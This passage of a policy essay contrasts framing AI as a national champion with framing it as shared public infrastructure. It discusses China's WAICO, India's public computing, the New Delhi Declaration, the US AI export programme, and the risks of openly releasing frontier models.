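The comparison with electricity is the least demanding, because it doesn't require anyone to share AI. It presents AI as a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, which implies that a country gains most by using it widely. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, write that "Beijing treats AI as infrastructure", and point to 18 fully automated port terminals and to DeepSeek's models in 260 Chinese hospitals. They draw on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that deploying a technology widely usually brings more benefit than pursuing small gains in performance. But they then explain how the West can win "the AI deployment race", so even the electricity comparison can be used to support competition between states.

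Chinese diplomats prefer to call AI a public good. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes it as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and calls for joint laboratories, shared data, cross-border open-source communities and a common standard for computing power. Economists use the term more strictly, for something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using, such as the light from a lighthouse. An open-weight model comes close once published. A chip doesn't, because its owner can deny others access and it can do only so much work at a time. The description therefore fits the models Chinese companies give away much better than it fits chips, which those companies are short of. UN members adopted a narrower version in their Global Digital Compact of 2024, which counts open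 AI models among "digital public goods" if they respect privacy and do no harm.

Other people want governments to build a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. Under its convention, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income. In the AI laboratory, governments would pool money for computers that few of them could afford alone, and scientists from every member country would use them.

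Some proposals for a new international AI organisation would cost more than $100 billion, according to Lawfare, which recommends settling funding early. It cites the World Health Organization as a warning, because over 75 per cent of the WHO's budget comes from voluntary contributions that donors can withdraw at any time. Although $100 billion is a large sum for an international body, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together would spend that much in about eight weeks at the rate they planned for 2026.

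India has the most developed version of public computing. Its government already runs digital public infrastructure, basic systems such as identity numbers and instant payments that companies and public offices can build on, and wants to treat AI similarly. The government's Press Information Bureau says in its account of "AI for All" that India wants AI to spread through farming, health care and schools rather than stay with a few firms or regions. Indian researchers and start-ups can rent chips from a national pool through a government-supported cloud. W.Media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI* reports that a national repository held 5,722 datasets and 251 models in December 2025. The repository is less open than a public library because contributors decide who may use their data.

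Switzerland has gone further with a single model, Apertus. Two of its public universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025 and published its training data and methods along with its weights.

### How the two frames differ

| | National-champion frame | Shared-infrastructure frame |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | States, with companies as their representatives | Governments acting together, public institutions, and developers who give models away |
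| What is scarce | Time, and first place | Access to chips, data and skilled people |
| What counts as success | Staying ahead of the rival, or getting the world to run on your technology | Cheap, reliable use by as many people as possible |
| Policies that follow | Export controls, help for leading companies, fewer rules | Shared computers, open models, training, common standards |
| Who promotes it | Mostly American politicians and AI companies | Chinese diplomats, the Indian government, UN officials, some investors and open-source developers |
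| What they gain | Contracts, lighter regulation, votes | Influence abroad, less dependence on American suppliers, more users |

Both frames favour spending on data centres, power stations and research. They differ mainly on whether people from rival countries should be able to use what this spending produces. Such access is a loss if AI is seen as a national champion, but it is the purpose of the project if AI is seen as shared infrastructure.

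The shared-infrastructure frame also leaves out questions that an electricity customer has to ask: who owns the grid, who sets the price and what happens after a dispute with the supplier. Speeches about AI for all seldom address the equivalent questions about AI.

### Counts and experiments

None of the counts of news and speeches described earlier had a category for shared infrastructure, so they don't show how often that frame appeared.

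A count would be hard to design because newspapers usually use "AI infrastructure" to mean data centres, and an article that mentions both AI and electricity is probably about power bills. Searching for "public good" or "AI for all" instead would miss articles like Rampell's, which compared models with coal and steam.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. GovAI's 2018 common-humanity message came closest to a shared-infrastructure text, but it was mainly a warning about catastrophe, and its readers had all just read about an arms race. A quarter of voters told American Compass that AI is not a race, which shows that some people already think this way, but not whether a politician could persuade the rest.

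An experiment that tests the national-champion frame could also compare it with the infrastructure frame. One group would read about DeepSeek's R1 as a Chinese victory, and another would read about it as a free tool, like a public road. The researchers would then ask both groups about chip controls, government use of Chinese models and public money for open models.

For now, the claim that such descriptions change policy rests on much weaker evidence. The Lowy Institute published an argument that Western talk of AI as a risk makes institutions hesitant, while China's language of national mission leads to coordinated adoption. Its author compares policy documents and draws on conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals. The author may be right about the hesitation, but China had a centralised state long before it described AI as a national mission, so the state could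 explain both the language and the coordination.

### Money, members and promises

The commitment with the most signatories also requires the least of them. Governments adopted the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The countries include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The endorsers recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources, but on how to provide it they only "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is "voluntary and non-binding". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages.

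The declaration does show that the frame can change what governments discuss. Singh, in the Carnegie Endowment's summit collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes how the focus of the summits moved from the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley in 2023 to adoption and development in New Delhi. But India chose the agenda as host, and the Trump administration didn't want to discuss global safety rules, so the frame wasn't the only cause.

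Investors pledged $250 billion for AI infrastructure in India at the summit, according to EnterpriseAM. Infrastructure here means buildings and machines, and the figure does not show whether the owners will share them. India's public programme is far smaller, but it pays for computing that people outside the big companies can use. The cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees for it in 2024, or roughly $1.25 billion, to be spent over five years.

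China has created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more have since joined, bringing the total to 37, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any member of the European Union. WAICO is meant to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work.

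It is too early to say what WAICO will do. SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership, and gives no budget for it. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), by November WAICO had 38 founding members, China was the first of them to approve the agreement, and preparations for full operation were continuing.

Xi's promises in Shanghai were more specific. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, open cooperation centres with six regional groups, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. The training comes to an average of about eight places a year for each of the roughly 130 countries usually counted as developing. The weather system may matter more, since a good flood warning can save lives even where nobody has AI training.

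Richer countries have put more money into shared computers, with mixed motives. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" to CERN and announced a €20 billion fund for them, partly so that Europe could keep up with others. In the United States, companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's research consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Scientists will share these resources, but Trump's order creating the mission compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's.

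The dates help a little in judging whether the frame caused any of this in China's case. SESEC traces WAICO to an initiative that Xi proposed in October 2023, well before R1 made Chinese open models famous, so the organisation didn't begin as a way to promote them. But the proposal came a year after the first big American chip controls, which had given China an obvious reason to want everyone to share. The idea of shared infrastructure and China's own interests both favoured sharing, so it is hard to separate their effects. The same problem arises with most American companies that talked about a race, because that idea also matched their interests.

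### Infrastructure for national ends

American officials use infrastructure language too. Trump's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created a programme to sell other countries complete packages of American chips, models and software. Its stated aims are "continued technological dominance" and less dependence on adversaries' AI. William Kimmitt, the under secretary who runs the International Trade Administration, wants the next generation of "global AI infrastructure" to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

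The rollout was slow and at times confused, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). But by July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times what it had expected, and department official David Fogel called the programme part of "a race America has to win" (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)).

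On 16 November the U.S. Department of Commerce picked 33 groups of companies, whose packages American diplomats will offer abroad from what officials call a menu. The chosen packages get government help in dealing with foreign governments, faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). While one part of the department was helping American companies fill data centres abroad, another tightened chip controls the same day, making it harder for data centres abroad to serve Chinese companies. About a week later the department announced a deal to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*).

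This is the nearest the United States has come to naming champions in the old industrial sense. The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). The phrase "national champions" may be the newspaper's rather than the department's. Anthropic's place on the reported list is striking because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

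The programme's supporters openly acknowledge that it creates dependence. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, in the Washington Examiner, says that a health ministry's choice of supplier becomes nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place, and treats this as a reason to hurry. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes developing countries as future customers and "potential footholds for Chinese competitors". Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry instead that the government will endorse deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right, the programme mostly adds a label to ordinary sales, whether AI is presented as a national champion or as shared infrastructure.

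China's offer can make countries dependent even when its models are free. A ministry might send its engineers on a Chinese AI course, where they learn to use Chinese tools. They then build on a Chinese model and later buy chips and cloud services that run it well. If the technical standards are also Chinese, changing supplier means redoing much of the work. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building roads, ports and railways abroad, but leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

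Some Chinese writers explicitly present sharing AI as China's side of the rivalry. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese open-source institute that describes two paths for the world, one open, inclusive and led by China, and the other made up of American export controls and technology blocs.

"Sovereign AI" combines the frames in another way. India's Press Information Bureau wants "sovereign, India-centric models" and shared repositories, partly to reduce dependence on outside suppliers. The Indian government talks about access for its own citizens and about control in its dealings with foreigners. These aims are compatible, and most countries run their water supply on the same principle, but countries that build AI infrastructure this way may share very little with one another.

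Few countries can afford to build everything AI requires alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepts that some dependence is inevitable because chips, data and specialists are concentrated in a few places. It suggests that developing countries pool what they have and copy each other's successes. A small country would still depend on others under that arrangement, but its dependence would be spread across several countries.

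### Useful whoever built it

People who defend shared AI can fairly reply that a selfish motive doesn't make a resource useless. The American armed forces built the satellite navigation system GPS for themselves, but the United States lets the whole world use it for free, and farmers, pilots and taxi drivers have benefited greatly. Similarly, a storm warning from a Chinese system protects a fisherman equally well whether Beijing wanted to help him or to impress his government.

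GPS also shows what the critics are worried about. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. The European Union and China built their own systems, largely because they didn't want to rely on one that Washington controlled. Although they had used GPS for years and found it valuable, they were right to want an alternative.

Knowing the supplier's motive is therefore less useful than knowing what would happen if the supplier withdrew. Someone who rents a model through a foreign company's cloud can lose access overnight, unlike someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The Institute for Progress recommends American-operated cloud services for countries that aren't close allies, because this brings the United States the greatest commercial and security advantages. If the supplier withdrew, a free open-weight Chinese model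 would leave its user more independent than many American packages would, at least until the user needed an update. Its other faults, such as censorship, are a separate matter.

### Where the power-grid comparison breaks down

A more serious objection is that frontier AI can itself be used as a weapon, whereas a power grid can only supply arms factories. Someone in South Korea reportedly broke into a bank with a tool built on a DeepSeek model. And once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't cut them off the way a utility can disconnect a dangerous customer.

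Treating AI as shared infrastructure gives a government no way of deciding what to keep closed. The main documents behind this frame touch on the problem without solving it. The Chinese action plan calls for an "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" but doesn't specify which resources are sensitive. The New Delhi Declaration supports open-source applications "where appropriate". Taken literally, the UN's condition that a digital public good should do no harm would exclude any model that can write malicious code. Xi did address the danger by asking for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

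Beijing seems to be deciding case by case which companies can take their models overseas. According to Stan, Chinese state media said in October 2026 that the government had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to do so. This seems at odds with the image of AI as shared infrastructure, because a company doesn't normally need clearance to distribute a public good.

The objection is much weaker against most of what governments are offering to share. Places on training courses, Indian-language datasets and flood warnings carry little risk of this kind. A shared computer carries some, but its operators can check who is using it and block misuse. The risk is concentrated in the most capable models, where it is a problem for the CERN version in particular. CERN can promise both to avoid military work and to publish everything, because few armies want its results. A laboratory that published the weights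 of a frontier model would in effect be doing military work, because armies could download and use them.

Nuclear technology may be a better comparison than electricity. In the 1950s the United States began helping other countries with civilian reactors, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency to combine such help with inspections. The arrangement spread power stations and cancer treatment. But Canada also gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Supplier countries then agreed on stricter rules for what they would export and to whom, and continued to share what the rules allowed.

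Restricting access to the best models also does harm, which treating AI as a national champion tends to obscure. The Treasury helped the largest American banks fix the flaws that Mythos Preview exposed, but a bank in a country without a leading developer depends on others to pass on the fixes. Wider access is harder to police for AI than for nuclear technology, though, because inspectors can tell a hospital's isotopes from bomb material, while the same AI model can help a bank find a flaw to repair or a thief find one to exploit.
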